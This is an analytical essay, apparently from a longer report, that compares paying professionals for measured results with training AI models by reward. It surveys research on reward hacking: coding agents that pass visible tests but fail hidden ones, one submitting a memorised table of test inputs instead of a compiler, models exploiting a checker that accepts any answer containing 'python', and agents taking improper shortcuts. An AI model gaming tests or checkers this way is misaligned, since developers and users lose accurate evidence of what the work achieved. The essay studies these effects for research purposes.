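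Competition between tasks explains part of the pattern. Teachers in Kenya and India could add coaching after hours and leave their lessons as they were. An Indian teacher who spent an hour on science earned no bonus for it, but the hour didn't lower her pupils' marks in maths. A surgeon had a stronger reason than lack of time to neglect her sickest patients, because operating on them harmed her score. Distortion is likely to be worst where valuable work lowers the score like this. The multitask model also allows for this case, which the previous section's geometry represents as a measure that points partly away from the goal.

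Results also depend on how closely the measure follows the goal and how easily people can raise it without doing the work. Rewarding reading and arithmetic did little harm in India because both are useful in every other subject. Kenyan teachers found it easier to get pupils to sit the exam than to teach better, though sitting an exam does little for a pupil. In Chicago, teachers could raise scores by changing pupils' answers. These opportunities depend on the measure's design and supervision, so the same profession can produce honest scores under one scheme and inflated ones under another.

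Professional norms are harder to assess, because none of the four studies measured them. They probably restrained many people. Most Chicago classrooms showed no sign of cheating even after the stakes rose, although the method misses a good deal of cheating. But norms didn't prevent patient selection in surgery, where the consequences were most serious. Dranove and colleagues cite a survey in which 63% of cardiac surgeons said that because of the report cards they accepted only healthier candidates for bypass surgery. Doctors may find it easier to justify refusing a risky operation to themselves than teachers do changing answers, because caution is often medically appropriate.

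Distortion is therefore common but not universal, and these cases fit the prediction that it depends on whether the rewarded and unrewarded tasks compete. They are weaker evidence on how large the distortion will be, because the four studies differ in country, profession, reward and supervision, and none varied the competition between tasks while holding the rest constant.

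## How far is training a model like paying an expert?

A developer who trains a model by reward is much like a school that pays for test scores. She can reward only what she can check, and she has to hope the rest of the work doesn't suffer. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield made this comparison in 2018. One of their examples is a system that OpenAI trained on a boat-racing video game, with the game's points as its reward. It learned to circle around targets that earned points and never finished the race.

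"Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment" treats a reward as an incomplete contract. Employers leave things out of contracts because they don't foresee them, because writing everything down costs too much, or because no court could verify them. Developers leave things out of rewards for the first two reasons too, but their third reason is that nobody yet knows how to turn some qualities into a reward.

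Another of their examples, from a 1994 paper by George Baker and colleagues, involves both credence goods and multitask agency. A repair shop that pays its mechanics for completed repairs, which are far easier to measure than the honesty of a diagnosis, encourages them to mislead customers about what their cars need.

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield's advice to AI developers follows Holmstrom and Milgrom. A developer can easily reward a self-driving car for arriving quickly without speeding or crashing, but not for helping traffic flow. If that matters too, she may have to reward quick arrival less than she could.

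*Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* also points out a difference between a model and an employee. Suppose a contract pays a worker for each box she carries across a room, and one day a vase is in her way. She walks around it because she knows that breaking it would lose her money, damage her reputation or at least embarrass her. A robot rewarded only for carrying boxes has no such reason to avoid the vase. The paper doesn't show how to calculate the harm a given reward will do, and *Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment* (2026) describes it as mostly a conceptual framework.

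### The argument that distortion is inevitable

Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, turn the comparison into a mathematical model. Reward hacking means scoring well on the reward without doing what its designer wanted. Their main result rests on four axioms, which they think no alignment researcher should deny:

1. Good work has at least two separate qualities.
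2. The evaluation covers fewer qualities than the work has.
3. Training moves the model's behaviour towards what the evaluation rewards.
4. The model has a limited amount of effort to divide among the qualities.

Each quality is worth w to the developer, and the reward puts a weight r on each evaluated quality. The model behaves as if an evaluated quality were worth λr + (1 − λ)w and an unevaluated one only (1 − λ)w, where λ is what Wang and Huang call the alignment gap. The model's behavior fully reflects the developer's goals when λ is 0 and depends only on the reward when λ is 1.

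Suppose a coding model divides one unit of effort between passing tests, which the developer evaluates, and writing readable code, which she doesn't. Each is worth 1 to her, and the quality of each is the square root of the effort the model puts into it. The reward weight is 1 and the alignment gap is 0.5, so the model acts as if the tests were worth 1 and readability 0.5. It divides its effort so that a little more would gain equally on either side:

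1 / (2√e₁) = 0.5 / (2√e₂)

This makes e₁ four times e₂, so the model puts 0.8 of its effort into the tests and 0.2 into readability, while the developer would want 0.5 on each. The value of the work falls from 1.414 to 1.342, about 5%.

Wang and Huang define a distortion index for each quality, which is the weight the model gives that quality divided by the weight the developer gives it. Here the index is 1 for the tests and 0.5 for readability. They suggest calculating it before deployment, because a developer can compute how a reward model's score responds to each quality. An employer can rarely do the same for the scores in a performance review.

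For qualities of equal value, the index correctly ranks how much effort each will get. Whether a quality gets too much effort depends on how its index compares with those of the other qualities. Wang and Huang claim that an evaluated quality with an index below 1 gets too little effort, but the example contradicts this if the reward weight is changed to 0.5. The index for the tests is then 0.75, yet the model puts 69% of its effort into them.

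### More tools, fewer checks

Their second main claim is that distortion gets worse as agents use more tools. Each tool adds at least one quality to evaluate, such as whether the model uses it correctly. Pairs of tools add more, such as whether the output of one is a suitable input for the other. If every pair matters, an agent with 10 tools has at least 55 qualities to evaluate and one with 100 has at least 5,050. A developer who can afford five checks per tool would cover 50 of the 55 but only 500 of the 5,050. As tools are added, coverage falls towards zero unless spending on evaluation grows as fast as the square of the number of tools.

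Wang and Huang conclude that reward hacking will grow without bound, but this last step needs a further assumption. The table shows how much of the possible value the developer loses as coverage falls, for a task with many equally valued qualities and the other numbers unchanged from the coding example.

| Share of qualities evaluated | Loss if each evaluated quality keeps the same reward | Loss if the same total reward falls on fewer qualities |
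|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5% | 5% |
| 10% | 4% | 29% |
| 1% | 0.5% | 71% |

The loss shrinks in the middle column because, as with a flat wage, a reward that covers almost nothing barely changes what the model does. The loss grows only if the reward gets stronger on the qualities it still covers.

The right-hand column is probably closer to practice. In a common training method, the developer scores a group of answers to the same question and compares each score with the group's average. Gupta and Joshi (2026) explain in *Checking the Checkers* that the method then divides the difference by the spread of the group's scores. A narrow check can therefore change the model as much as a broad one.

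### What the word "inevitable" rests on

Some of the necessary assumptions are not among the axioms, including that effort on one quality does nothing for another. If each unit of effort on the tests instead helps readability as much as a quarter of a unit of direct effort would, the loss falls from 5% to under 2%. At half a unit, the loss disappears, because the developer too would want all the effort to go into the tests. Wang and Huang accept that such links weaken the distortion but say that they can't eliminate it, which this case contradicts.

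The fixed amount of effort also matters, because putting more into one quality leaves less for the others. It also affects how to interpret the result, because Wang and Huang compare the model's work with the best possible use of the same effort, not with its work before training. If training also made the model more capable, as if it had three units of effort instead of one, it would put 0.6 into readability. That is too small a share of three units, but more than the 0.5 that readability would have received under an ideal division of the original unit. Unevaluated work can therefore improve even if it gets too small a share of the effort.

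The result also requires an alignment gap above zero and at least one valued quality that the reward misses. Wang and Huang think a single overall score can't avoid the second condition, since one number can guide the model in only one direction, but that direction may be the right one. In the school example, the head teacher's overall impression was a single number, and it wasn't distorted. A developer rarely has an undistorted overall score, but that depends on her particular measure and doesn't follow from the axioms.

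### No risk and no wage

Holmstrom and Milgrom's formula lowers the reward when a measure is noisy, because the agent dislikes risk. A model under training has no income to protect, so that reason doesn't apply. A developer also doesn't have to make the job worth taking, because the model can't refuse it.

The case for weak rewards on competing tasks still applies, because it holds even when the measure has no noise. It still depends on the agent doing some unmeasured work without pay. A model's equivalent is whatever it learned before the reward began, often by imitating people. Developers can protect this by subtracting a penalty from the reward when the model's answers drift too far from those of its earlier version. A large penalty works much like a weak incentive. But according to *Rate or Fate?* (2026), a study of training with unreliable checkers, the penalty can't turn a misleading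 checker into a useful one.

Noise lengthens a developer's training but doesn't require a risk premium. Suppose a checker accepts 10% of wrong answers and rejects 20% of right ones. A right answer then earns 0.8 on average and a wrong one 0.1, so training still favours right answers, but by 0.7 instead of the 1 that a perfect checker would give. Gupta and Joshi reviewed 58 studies and found that random errors mostly slow learning. In one study, a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, rose from 5% to 72% on a set of maths problems even though the checker gave reversed verdicts on 40% of the training questions, compared with 76% when the checker was correct. But a Llama model of similar size collapsed when 30% of the verdicts were reversed, and random errors can lower the final result if the training budget is fixed.

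Errors that a model can learn to trigger are much more harmful. In a controlled experiment that Gupta and Joshi describe, the checker accepted any answer containing the word "python", and the model's accuracy ended at 0.6% instead of 85.6%. More training doesn't average out such an error, because each round rewards the model for triggering it. The model didn't exploit a similar trigger that worked only half the time.

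This distinction also helps explain an apparent contradiction between two papers, *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) and *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026). The first paper's controlled-noise experiments used random errors and did not model persistent blind spots in the checker. The second paper also studied wrong answer keys written by models and notes that errors in real data are often systematic.

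The economists' distinction between noise and distortion therefore also applies to training a model, though a flaw in the measure does most harm when the model can find it. But the evidence is narrow. Of the 46 studies in the review that trained a model, 44 used one from the Qwen family, and most of the tasks were mathematical.

### Skill that spreads to unchecked work

In India, bonuses for maths and language also raised science scores. If AI training had a similar effect, developers could train a model on work that is cheap to check and also improve the work they don't check. Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Where and What to Reward?*, tested this by training copies of a small model, Qwen3-4B-Base, on 5,000 prompts each. One copy worked on competition maths problems and earned a reward only for a correct final answer. Another answered ordinary chat requests and received rewards from a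 reward model. A third trained on an equal mix of the two.

| Training | Maths | Code | Open-ended chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.6 | 58.5 | 4.3 |
| Maths problems, checked answers | 79.8 | 82.9 | 29.9 |
| Chat requests, reward model | 79.2 | 82.3 | 61.2 |
| Half of each | 81.0 | 81.7 | 46.5 |

*(Percentages on the benchmarks MATH500, HumanEval and AlpacaEval 2. The last is a win rate, with another language model as judge.)*

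Training on checked maths raised the chat score from 4.3 to 29.9, so the two kinds of work were complementary. But training on chat achieved about twice that score. More checked problems didn't close the gap, since a model that other researchers had trained on 46 times as many questions, from many fields, scored 30.3. The multitask model predicts this for a distorted measure. Adding a second measure worked better, as it did for the school that graded essays as well as tests.

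Part of the increase from 4.3 may reflect the model learning to answer requests at all, since it started without training in conversation. The chat scores are also weak evidence about professional advice, because a language model assigned them rather than a doctor or a lawyer.

Training with a faulty checker can make a model worse at tasks the checker doesn't grade. Gupta and Joshi cite a case in which a small Llama model's score on a separate general test fell from 73.9 to 43.9 after training with uncorrected checker errors.

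### Incentives in the prompt

Training changes a model's behaviour directly, whereas an employer can only offer terms and wait for a reaction. Once trained, a model can also react to terms. Malenfant (2026) tested this in *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models*, using Holmström's theory of teams, in which one member bears the burden of work that mainly helps others.

In the main test, an agent could earn 0.35 by answering a question of its own, or pay a fee to discover a danger that another agent faced. If it discovered the danger, the team succeeded and earned 1 in total, of which the agent received a stated share. A selfish agent should therefore pay only if its share is above 0.35 plus the fee. With a fee of 0.10, its share must be above 45%.

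OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol followed this rule closely. It never paid when its share was just below the threshold and always paid when the share was just above it. Across nine fees, its switching point differed from the predicted one by an average of 0.013. Claude Opus 4.8 and Nemotron-3 Ultra also switched near the predicted points, with average errors of 0.030 and 0.024.

A purely selfish agent wouldn't have made some of the other choices. Claude Fable 5 paid in 98% of the decisions where paying left it worse off, and Opus 4.8 did so in 46%, although both models understood the payoffs perfectly. Their stated reasons sometimes mentioned protecting the other agent. The laboratory sellers of gaskets and coolers varied in a similar way. But Malenfant put the payoffs in the prompt, so this experiment doesn't show what a training reward would do.

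In a second part of the study, which comes closer to training, Malenfant had models revise their own instructions to raise their score. With the new instructions, Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 raised its team success rate from 22% to 100%, while the share of agents paying to discover a danger fell from 51% to almost zero. The instructions relied on a pattern in the game, in which the option that looked best was always the dangerous one. When Malenfant removed this pattern, the success rate fell to 12.5%, and when he reversed it, the rate fell to zero.

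### How often models hack their rewards

In *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026), coding agents build 30 pieces of software, from a small file reader to an operating system. The agents can see tests that check one feature at a time. Hidden tests check whether the features work together, as the written specification requires. *SpecBench* measures reward hacking as the difference between the scores on the two sets of tests.

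The agents passed nearly all the visible tests. Anthropic's Claude Code scored 43 to 48 percentage points lower on the hidden tests than on the visible ones. The largest gap for any program was 21 points when the reference version had fewer than 10,000 lines, and 100 points when it had more than 25,000. One agent submitted a 2,900-line table of memorised test inputs instead of a compiler.

This measure mixes hacking with honest failure. An agent that tried to build the whole system but couldn't make its parts work together would also show a gap. Weaker models had larger gaps, which suggests that some of the gap comes from lack of skill. An undercover customer has the same trouble telling a dishonest mechanic from a careless one.

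In *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, Thaman (2026) instead used activity logs to count how often agents took improper shortcuts when an honest solution was available. Across 13 models, the rate ranged from 0% to 13.9%. DeepSeek-R1-Zero had the highest rate. Its developers trained it by reinforcement learning without first training it to imitate examples. The rate was 0.6% for DeepSeek-V3, which has the same base but was trained mainly by imitation. The two models' later training differed in other ways, so reinforcement learning may not explain the whole difference.

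When Thaman made the test environment harder to exploit, the rate of shortcuts fell by 88% and the agents solved as many tasks as before. Jacob and Levitt hoped for a similar effect from better supervision of Chicago's tests. But models that rarely took shortcuts on the standard tasks did so more often on harder versions, so a rate near zero may not hold on other tasks.

Even a cheating rate of zero wouldn't refute Wang and Huang's result, which is about neglect. A model that never cheats can still write code that passes the tests but is hard to maintain.

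### Why a solved problem is not enough

Unlike the multitask model, the credence goods model separates the different ways of serving a client badly. Economists didn't build it to describe AI training, so its implications for training are inferences rather than evidence.

A reward for solving the problem resembles liability. It discourages undertreatment because a model that recommends a gasket for a broken cooler gets no reward. Liability also prevented most overtreatment in the laboratory, but only because the sellers paid for the parts. A model has no such expense, so the reward doesn't discourage it from recommending a cooler when a gasket would do.

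Uncertainty makes this worse. Suppose half of all cars need a cooler and the model's diagnosis is right 80% of the time, whichever fault the car has. The model fixes 90% of the cars if it follows its diagnosis and all of them if it recommends a cooler every time. A reward of 1 for each car that runs therefore trains the model to ignore its diagnosis.

The developer can correct this by deducting something for each cooler. With a deduction of 0.4, which is the cooler's extra cost of 4 as a share of the car's value of 10, the three possible policies earn:

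| Policy | Reward without deduction | Reward with deduction |
|---|---|---|
| Follow the diagnosis | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| Always recommend a cooler | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| Always recommend a gasket | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Any deduction between 0.2 and 0.8 would make following the diagnosis the best policy, so the developer needs only a rough estimate of the cost plus any harm to the client. This is easier than setting the exactly equal markups that verifiability alone requires.

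Researchers can measure overtreatment directly in software. Goel, Steenhoek and Hu (2026), in *How Much Do Coding Agents Over-Edit, and Why?*, collected 7,660 test-passing changes that 18 models had made to existing programs. They removed one block of changed lines at a time and reran the tests. If the program still passed, they counted the block as unneeded.

On a set of 500 Python tasks, the typical model changed 2.33 times as many lines as the human developers. Most of the extra edits were new tests and documentation. On average, 11% of the blocks of code in a model's change were unneeded, compared with about 14% for the developers. Under a stricter check, which also examined how each block changed the program's behaviour, the models had the higher share of unneeded blocks. The data therefore don't clearly show that models overtreat more than people do.

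They do show that a pass rate is a poor measure of overtreatment. Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.7 Flash each solved about 81% of the tasks, but Sonnet left 0.34 unneeded blocks of code per task and Gemini left 1.23. A reward for passing the tests would be almost the same for both. Across all 18 models, the pass rate was unrelated to the share of code that was needed. On a second set of longer tasks, the models that solved more left more unneeded code.

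Goel and colleagues examined some of the unneeded blocks of code further and found that 89% changed what the program did, so the unneeded code was not harmless padding. They also cite a study by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, in which software maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the changes that passed the tests.

Removing unneeded code automatically is harder than measuring it. When Goel and colleagues used only tests available to the models during the work, they found two thirds of the unneeded code. But more than half of what they removed was needed, and 11% of the changes no longer solved the task.

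### What a model would learn from the records

Training by imitation uses no reward that could be corrected, so the AI learns whatever the experts recorded. The credence goods model predicts which part of a record to distrust, depending on the rules the expert worked under. The last column of the table gives the results from the basic market in the 2011 experiment.

| Rules | Predicted bills | Predicted treatment | Observed in the laboratory |
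|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | Always for the major treatment | Always the minor treatment, if clients come at all | 88% overcharging, 53% undertreatment |
| Liability only | Always at the higher price | Matches need | 75% overcharging, 3% overtreatment |
| Verifiability only | True | Matches need if markups are equal | 60% undertreatment, 5% overtreatment |
| Both | True | Matches need | 3% overtreatment |

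Under liability alone, a developer should train a model on what the mechanic did and ignore what he charged for. If half the cars need a cooler and mechanics behave like the laboratory sellers, 88% of the bills will be for a cooler, but only 59% of the cars billed for one will have received it. A model trained on the bills would greatly overestimate how often coolers break. This matters in practice because insurance claims are plentiful but are themselves bills, and the Austrian repair shops inflated their bills when they expected an insurer to pay.

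Verifiability alone leads to the opposite problem. The bills are accurate, but they can be for the wrong repair. At the laboratory rates, 39% of the cars with a new gasket would have needed a cooler. A developer who checked each record against the parts used would find no errors but would still train the model to undertreat.

If she also knows which cars ran afterwards, she can discard the records of failed repairs. This imposes liability after the fact and removes all the undertreatment. But broken coolers, the more serious fault, fall from half of the original cases to 29% of those that remain, so the model would see fewer examples of them.

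The filter does not screen out overtreatment, because a car that has had an unnecessary repair still runs. Overtreatment was rare in the laboratory but seems to be common in real garages and surgeries.

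## Which professions can supply cheap training signals?

The credence goods and multitask models suggest five questions for a developer to ask about a profession before training an AI on its work.

### Five tests

1. Can an outsider see what the expert did? If not, bills and case notes may describe work that never took place, and a model that imitates them learns from false records.
2. Can anyone tell from the outcome what the client needed? Where outcomes hide overtreatment, a reward for success encourages it.
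3. How much of what clients value has any measure? The less a measure covers, the more it can distort the work.
4. Do measured and unmeasured effort compete? If they do, a strong reward damages the unmeasured work. If one makes the other easier, even a narrow measure may be good enough.
5. What does one check cost, and how long does it take? Reinforcement learning needs thousands of checks.

A developer can solve only the last of these problems by spending more money. Paying for more checks or waiting longer for results doesn't help if the results don't show what the client needed.

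### Ten professions compared

The entries in the table are judgements rather than measurements, and they are based on the two theories, the field studies and how each profession usually works.

| Profession | Can an outsider see what was done? | Does the outcome show what was needed? | How much of the value has a measure? | Do measured and unmeasured effort compete? | Cost and delay of a check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
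| Software development | Yes, the change history records every edit | Partly. Tests catch failures but not needless code | Much of what the program does, little of how easy it is to maintain | Often. A quick fix can pass the tests and complicate later work | Almost free, in seconds or minutes |
| Tax preparation | Yes, the return shows every figure | Rarely. An accepted return may claim too much or too little | Nearly all the arithmetic, little of the advice | Yes, if the measure is the size of the refund | Seconds for sums, years for an audit that may never come |
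| Computer repair | Only if the client can recognise the parts | It shows undertreatment but not overtreatment | Whether the machine works, but not whether it needed each part | Yes. Replacing more parts makes success surer | Minutes to test, longer for an expert to inspect |
| Radiology | Yes, other doctors can reread the scan | Sometimes, if a biopsy or operation follows | Much of the detection, less of how useful the report is | Yes, if the measure counts finds but not false alarms | Minutes for a second reading, weeks to years for confirmation |
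| Dentistry | Partly, from X-rays and notes | Rarely. A filled healthy tooth feels fine | Pain and lasting repairs, but not restraint | Yes. Treating doubtful teeth prevents visible failures | One visit for a second opinion, years for an untreated tooth |
| Litigation | Filings are public, but advice is private | Hardly ever. Each case happens once | Deadlines, citations and results, but not judgement | Yes. Refusing weak cases raises the win rate | Seconds for a citation, years for a verdict |
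| Financial advice | Trades and fees are on record, conversations often aren't | No. Luck hides both good and bad advice | Returns and fees, but not suitability | Yes. Chasing returns means taking risks | Prices are free, but separating skill from luck takes decades or more |
| Teaching | Only by watching lessons | Partly. Scores show progress but not its cause | Basic skills well, curiosity poorly | It varies. They complemented each other in India | Cheap per pupil, but months of waiting |
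| Psychotherapy | Only from recordings, which need consent | No. Some clients would have recovered anyway | Symptoms that a questionnaire covers | Possibly. Quick relief may displace lasting change | Minutes for a questionnaire, years to see relapses |
| Scientific research | Partly. Papers omit most failed attempts | It can show that a claim is true, but rarely that it was worth pursuing | Correctness in some fields, importance in few | Yes. Publishable results compete with careful ones | Seconds for a formal proof, months for a replication |

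Software development is the best source of training signals because its records are complete and its tests are fast. Its main weakness is that code can pass the tests even if nobody needed it or it is hard to maintain. Tax return calculations and radiology scans followed by a conclusive biopsy are also good sources. Psychotherapy, financial advice and litigation are poor sources because their outcomes are weak evidence of whether the expert served the client well.

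Even a strong source like radiology has a gap in its records, because doctors mostly biopsy patients whose scans look suspicious. Suppose a radiologist reads 1,000 scans, 20 of which show a tumour, and flags 60 patients. Biopsies confirm 16 tumours and show that the other 44 flags were false alarms. Nobody checks the remaining 940 patients, so in the hospital's records she appears to have found every tumour, although she found only 80%. A developer who trained a model on the confirmed cases alone would have no examples of the tumours she missed. The hospital could fill the gap by following up the patients she didn't flag, but this takes years.

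Financial advice supplies a poor training signal for a different reason. Anyone can look up an investment's return for free, but the return depends far more on luck than on the adviser's skill. Suppose an adviser's good judgement adds 1 percentage point a year, while luck moves her annual results by a standard deviation of 10 points. It would take 400 years of results to establish her skill by the usual statistical standard, which requires an effect to be twice its standard error. Pooling results from many of her clients helps less than one might expect, because they hold similar investments and so share the same luck.

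Most lawsuits settle before a verdict, and nobody can rerun a case to see what a different strategy would have achieved. A lawyer can also improve her record by turning away weak cases, as New York's surgeons turned away very ill patients.

### Tasks within a profession

In tax preparation, the sums are easy to check but the advice is not. Suppose a freelance designer asks her tax adviser whether she should form a company. The right answer depends on her future profits, on changes in the law and on how much paperwork she is willing to do. Her returns will add up every year even if the advice was bad, so checking the sums won't reveal the mistake.

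Software can only partly check a tax return. It can confirm that the return follows from the client's figures, but it can't detect income the client forgot to mention or easily determine whether a large refund comes from skilled advice or a risky claim. A developer could safely reward a model for correct calculations, which would probably also help it compare the two business structures. Rewarding it for larger refunds would encourage it to take risks with the client's money.

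Tasks within other professions vary as widely in how easy they are to check. A lawyer can use a database to confirm in seconds that a case cited in a brief exists, but not that the client should have rejected a settlement. A researcher's statistics are easier to check than her choice of question. Choosing individual tasks therefore makes more sense for a developer than choosing whole professions.

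*What Can Machines Learn and What Does It Mean for Occupations* (Erik Brynjolfsson, Tom Mitchell and Daniel Rock, 2018) scored 18,156 tasks for their suitability for machine learning and found similar variety. Most occupations included some suitable tasks, but machine learning could fully automate few occupations.

### The cost of a check

A model can write the designer's tax advice in seconds, while finding out whether it was good takes years. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, build a theoretical model of the economy around this difference. In their model, the cost of automating a task falls as computing power and accumulated knowledge grow. The cost of verifying it depends on people:

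cost to verify = wage × feedback delay / experience

The wage is what the person checking the work earns. The feedback delay is the time it takes to find out whether the work was good, which is milliseconds for some programming errors and years for a start-up investment. Experience reduces the cost because an expert can often anticipate the result. The formula includes waiting time as well as active work, on the grounds that whoever approves the work is responsible for any mistake until someone discovers it.

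Suppose a reviewer earns $100 an hour and has an experience level of 10. Checking work whose result appears after an hour costs $10. If the result takes a working year of 2,000 hours, the check costs $20,000. A firm that will spend at most $500 on a check can check only work whose result appears within 50 hours.

Whether a task is worth automating depends on how the cost of automation compares with a worker's wage. Whether anyone will check it depends on how the cost of verification compares with the firm's budget. Together these comparisons give four zones:

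| | Affordable to verify | Too expensive to verify |
|---|---|---|
| Cheap to automate | Safe Industrial Zone | Runaway Risk Zone |
| Expensive to automate | Human Artisan Zone | Pure Tacit Zone |

Tasks within the same profession can fall into different zones. Tax arithmetic belongs in the Safe Industrial Zone, while advice about forming a company probably belongs in the Runaway Risk Zone. Catalini and colleagues describe work with long delays, such as corporate strategy and venture capital, as "dangerously easy to fake", because a model can do well on short-term measures long before anyone discovers the real result.

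Hiring a more experienced reviewer can make checking more expensive. If a reviewer with four times the experience checks four times as fast but earns eight times as much, each check costs twice as much. Catalini and colleagues expect firms to pay for such reviewers mainly where mistakes cost the firm itself a lot, as in health care and finance. Elsewhere, firms will tend to use the output unchecked.

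The formula works less well for credence goods. The truth about an unneeded repair may never come out, so the feedback delay is infinite and the formula gives an infinite verification cost, however experienced the reviewer. But a good mechanic could examine the old cooler and see within minutes that it was sound. Waiting for an outcome and paying an expert to inspect the work are separate kinds of check, and a developer needs to price both. Checking the outcome is usually cheaper for a short program, while inspection may be the only option for a cooler or a tooth.

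Professions whose members already check each other's work can more easily supply training signals, because the checks leave records that a developer can use. Programmers comment on each other's code, senior lawyers correct juniors' drafts, and some screening programmes have two radiologists read every scan. Experts who correct a machine's work also produce data that helps to replace them, which Catalini and colleagues call the "codifier's curse".

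The supply of good reviewers may also shrink. In the model, experience grows with time spent on routine work or deliberate practice, and a fixed share of it fades each year. If people spend half their time on routine work and a tenth on practice, and a tenth of their experience fades each year, their experience settles at (0.5 + 0.1) / 0.1 = 6. If automation cuts routine work to a fifth of their time, it settles at 3, and each check costs twice as much at the same wage. This result follows from the model's assumptions, and nobody has yet measured how large the effect is. Still, today's price for an expert's judgement may be a poor guide to the future price.

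### Records as a by-product of work

Professional records cost a developer little if people produce them anyway. Farboodi, Koh and Xia (2026), in *Data-Driven Automation*, model an economy in which every unit of work adds one unit of data about that task. The data never lose their value, and AI's productivity at the task is

f × (amount of data)^η

The exponent η lies between 0 and 1, so each additional record helps less than the one before. If η is 0.5, a developer needs four times as much data to double productivity. The factor f differs between tasks, and Farboodi and colleagues suggest it may be higher for tasks that are easier to verify, because each unit of work on them yields more usable data. With η at 0.5, a task with half the f of another needs four times as many records to reach the same productivity.

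Such an advantage can grow over time, because people buy more of what AI does cheaply and so create more data about it. Suppose that writing code has twice the f of giving advice, and that data about one are no use for the other. The eventual gap in data depends on σ, which measures how readily the economy replaces one task with another. With η at 0.5, code eventually has 1.6 times as much data as advice if σ is 0.5, 4 times as much if σ is 1, and 64 times as much if σ is 1.5. If σ is above 2, the gap can widen forever, and AI may never take over some tasks.

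Skills that carry over from one task to another reduce this imbalance. If data about code improve legal reasoning, and data about legal reasoning improve tax advice, then data about code indirectly improve tax advice. Farboodi and colleagues show that if such chains link all tasks, AI eventually takes over all of them, although this may take a very long time. They leave open how strong the links are in practice.

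If AI can't yet do a task at all, its use produces no data, so AI companies hire lawyers, doctors and bankers to label examples. Farboodi and colleagues regard this lack of data as a "cold start" problem, which enough labelling or better recording of people at work might eventually solve.

The credence goods model gives a reason to doubt that more recording will be enough. In the formula used in *Data-Driven Automation*, a record of an unnecessary repair adds as much to productivity as a record of a necessary one. The formula's shape comes from research on how a model's errors on its training task shrink as data grow, and Farboodi and colleagues acknowledge that treating lower error as higher economic productivity is a "substantial" assumption. A model trained on a million dental records will predict dentists' decisions more accurately than one trained on a thousand, including any decisions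 to fill healthy teeth.

The number of records is therefore a poor guide to a profession's usefulness as a source. Dentists, garages and financial advisers produce many records without establishing which treatments or products their clients needed. A smaller collection of scans with biopsy results may be more useful.

### An index of every occupation

Tomei and Klein Teeselink (2026), in *What Jobs Can AI Learn?*, try to score all American occupations on how easily reinforcement learning could teach their tasks to a language model. They use O\*NET, a database that describes 894 occupations through 17,951 tasks. They have a language model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, judge whether each task requires a physical body. Tasks that do (43.9% of those scored) get a zero, and the model rates the rest from 1 to 10 on eight dimensions.

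| Dimension | What earns a 10 | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Verification | A program can check the result with certainty | 5.2 |
| Simulability | Developers can copy the setting digitally at trivial cost | 5.6 |
| Observability | All the relevant information exists in digital form | 5.8 |
| Variability | Every case has the same structure | 4.4 |
| Decision depth | The task takes a single step | 5.4 |
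| Feedback | Every step gets an immediate and specific signal | 5.9 |
| Tool access | The task is pure text or code, or software can do it directly | 6.6 |
| Tangibility | The result is a self-contained product that a grader can inspect | 6.6 |

The RL Feasibility Index averages the eight ratings and rescales the result to run from 0 (all ones) to 100 (all tens). An occupation's score is the average of its tasks' scores, weighted by importance. A task's ratings depend on who does it. Preparing reports is easy to train when a statistical assistant is formatting tables, but much harder when a chief sustainability officer is weighing evidence from many sources.

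Tax preparers score 70.85, which puts them among the ten highest-scoring occupations. Data entry keyers, proofreaders and payroll clerks also score very high. Forty-seven occupations score zero because all their tasks are physical. In an earlier version of the index, which used an older Gemini model as scorer, dishwashers, stonemasons and floor layers scored zero.

The index has a correlation of 0.91 with a widely used measure of AI's reach that Tyna Eloundou and colleagues published in 2024. That measure rates tasks by whether a language model could at least halve the time they take. Much of the agreement arises because both measures give physical work very low scores. Among digital tasks alone, the correlation is 0.38, so AI's ability to help with a digital task today is a fairly poor guide to how suitable the task is for training, as scored by the index.

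### How far to trust the scores

Verification has the second-lowest average of the eight dimensions but counts for only an eighth of the score. A task that nobody can verify (rated 1) scores 68 out of 100 if its other seven ratings are 8, while a task that a program can check perfectly (rated 10) scores only 51 if its other ratings are 5.

Tomei and Klein Teeselink defend equal weights by arguing that a task developers can verify but not simulate is no more suitable than one they can simulate but not verify. This supports treating the two dimensions alike, but it also suggests that reinforcement learning needs both, whereas an average lets a high rating on one make up for a low rating on the other. If the lowest rating decided the score, the unverifiable task would get 0 instead of 68. The index already gives a zero to any task that requires a body, whatever its other qualities.

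Such extreme cases are probably uncommon, because tasks that score well on one dimension tend to score well on most of the others. A single underlying factor accounts for 69% of the variation in the ratings. Tool access is the exception, since its correlation with verification is only 0.03. A task therefore gains points for consisting of text even if nobody can judge the text's quality.

The verification ratings may be too high because the scoring model's instructions cover methods that are plausible within five years, including AI judges and rubrics. A high rating therefore shows that developers could probably construct some reward, but that reward might not favour good work.

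Another caveat is that language models did the scoring. When Tomei and Klein Teeselink repeated the exercise with GPT-5.6 Luna and GLM-5.3, the occupation scores from any two of the three models had a correlation of about 0.97. Agreement on individual tasks was lower, with correlations of 0.87 to 0.90, and GLM-5.3 gave digital tasks an average score of about 60, while the other two gave them 52. Even where the models agree, they may make the same errors, because all three used the same instructions and were probably trained on similar text.

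The correlation with the older measure also depends on who did the rating. It is 0.38 with ratings by GPT-4 but −0.10 with human ratings of the same kind, so the small amount of agreement among digital tasks may come partly from tendencies that language models share. With the older Gemini model as scorer, the correlation was 0.15. The index probably distinguishes a stonemason from a payroll clerk reliably, but developers have more reason for caution when choosing between two kinds of office work.

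### Where the index and the theories disagree

Counsellors score about 35, which is 5 to 7 points above the median occupation. Yet Tomei and Klein Teeselink use psychotherapy outcomes as their example of work that only contested professional judgement can assess, and psychotherapy has some of the weakest results in the table of ten professions. Counsellors score above the median mainly because they mostly talk and write, while many other occupations include physical tasks, which score zero and lower the median to 28.9. For digital tasks alone, the median is 56.4.

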